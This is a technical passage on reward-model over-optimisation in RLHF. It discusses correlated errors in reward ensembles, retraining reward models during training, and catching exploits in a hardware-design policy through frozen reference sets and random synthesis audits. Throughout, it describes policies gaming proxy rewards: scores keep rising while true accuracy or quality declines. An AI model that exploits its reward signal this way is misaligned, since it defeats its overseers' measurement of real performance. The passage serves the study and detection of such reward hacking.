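An ensemble averages several reward models so that their individual errors partly cancel. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that gains on a proxy carry over to the true reward if the two are close enough on the starting model's outputs, and uses this to explain why averaging helps. But averaging removes only errors that differ between the models. If $m$ models have errors with variance $v$, and any two errors have correlation $c$, the error of the average has variance

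$$v\left(c + \frac{1-c}{m}\right)$$

Averaging the scores of five reward models with uncorrelated errors reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's. With a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and even infinitely many models would leave 50%. If every model overrates a habit by 2 points, the average also overrates it by 2 points.

Models that share their pretraining are especially likely to share errors. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* describes earlier experiments in which ensembles with different pretraining seeds held up better under optimisation than ensembles that differed only in fine-tuning. Even the more varied ensembles didn't eliminate reward hacking. PRISM's five models share a pretrained base, but they form a LoRA ensemble. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which such ensembles resisted hacking better than ensembles that share everything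 except a final layer. HLS-Seek's ten dropout passes are even less varied, because they come from one trained network.

Fu and colleagues tested a variant that needs less compute because it averages the weights of five reward models into one. After one pass of PPO, the policy trained with the averaged model won 60.7% of comparisons against the starting model, while a policy trained with a single reward model won 0.1%. The win rate with the averaged model declined during a second pass.

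*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems and rewarded it with the average verdict of four language models from different families. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, improved at first but fell with longer training, while the average verdict kept rising. One of the four evaluators was the model being trained, so the ensemble wasn't fully independent, but the other three were frozen and didn't prevent the decline.

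### Updating the reward model during training

New labels on the policy's current outputs can correct errors that every model in an ensemble shares. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tests this by repeatedly collecting new labels from a gold model, retraining the reward model and optimising the policy again. Over-optimisation weakened with each round but never disappeared, and the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

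Restarting from the original policy in each round was the most robust choice, but it limited how much the policy could improve. HLS-Seek keeps training the same policy, so bad behaviour learned from an early comparator can persist until later rewards remove it. Its new labels also miss the comparator's confident errors, which most need correction.

*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) avoids new labels by retraining the reward model in stages on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's outputs. The resulting policies reached a higher final reward than standard PPO. But for HLS-Seek, reweighting could do little about pragma combinations that the original search did not include.

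### Monitoring with frozen references and random audits

To measure progress that win rates within a group can't show, an engineer can freeze a copy of the comparator and a set of reference designs with known synthesis results. The set might contain ten designs for each of 50 kernels, ranging from poor to the best known.

At each checkpoint, the policy writes new designs for these kernels. The frozen comparator predicts how often they beat the references, and the synthesis tool shows how often they actually do. Suppose the results look like this:

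| Step | Predicted win rate | Win rate after synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 62% | 60% |
| 6,000 | 78% | 71% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 64% |

These invented figures would be evidence of over-optimisation after step 6,000, so the engineer could return to the checkpoint from that step. A small constant gap is less worrying, because the labels give only partial credit for trade-offs. If the policy beats nearly all the references, the reference set needs stronger designs.

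Fu and colleagues' results for chat suggest that such a check can work. The reward model's predicted win rate against fixed reference answers at first tracked an outside judge's verdicts, but the relationship weakened once the predicted rate passed about 80%.

Checkpoints may miss errors that affect only some kernels. Random audits check for these errors during training by synthesising candidates with stable scores. Fallback synthesis never tests such candidates. An audit can compare a candidate with a reference design for the same kernel and check whether the comparator picked the better one, so it needs only one tool run.

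If the comparator is wrong on 5% of these comparisons, $n$ independent audits all miss the problem with probability $0.95^n$. To find at least one error with 95% probability, the engineer needs

$$1 - 0.95^n \geq 0.95, \qquad n \geq \frac{\log 0.05}{\log 0.95} \approx 58.4$$

So 59 audits are enough. At 45 seconds each, they take about 44 minutes of tool time. Rarer errors need many more audits:

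| Error rate | Audits for a 95% chance of finding an error |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |

A single error doesn't prove there is a serious problem, because a comparator that is wrong only 0.5% of the time has about a 26% chance of making at least one error in 59 audits. After finding an error, the engineer should audit more candidates and check whether the errors share a coding habit, because the policy can learn a shared habit.

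The timing of the audits also matters. If 59 audits are spread over the whole run and a 5% error rate appears only in the last tenth, the average error rate is 0.5% and the audits will probably miss the errors. Running 59 audits at each of ten checkpoints would take about 7.4 hours, far less than the fallback synthesis takes.

Auditing the winner of each group finds an exploit sooner than auditing designs at random. If 1% of designs contain a pattern that always wins, about 3.9% of groups of four have at least one such design, so about 3.9% of winners contain the pattern. For a 95% chance of finding it, the engineer needs 75 audits instead of 299. Winners aren't a fair sample for estimating the overall error rate, though, so some audits should be of random designs.

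Adding the audited designs to the replay buffer would give the comparator its first corrections on confident errors. The engineer should keep some results out of the buffer so that they remain a fair test of the comparator.
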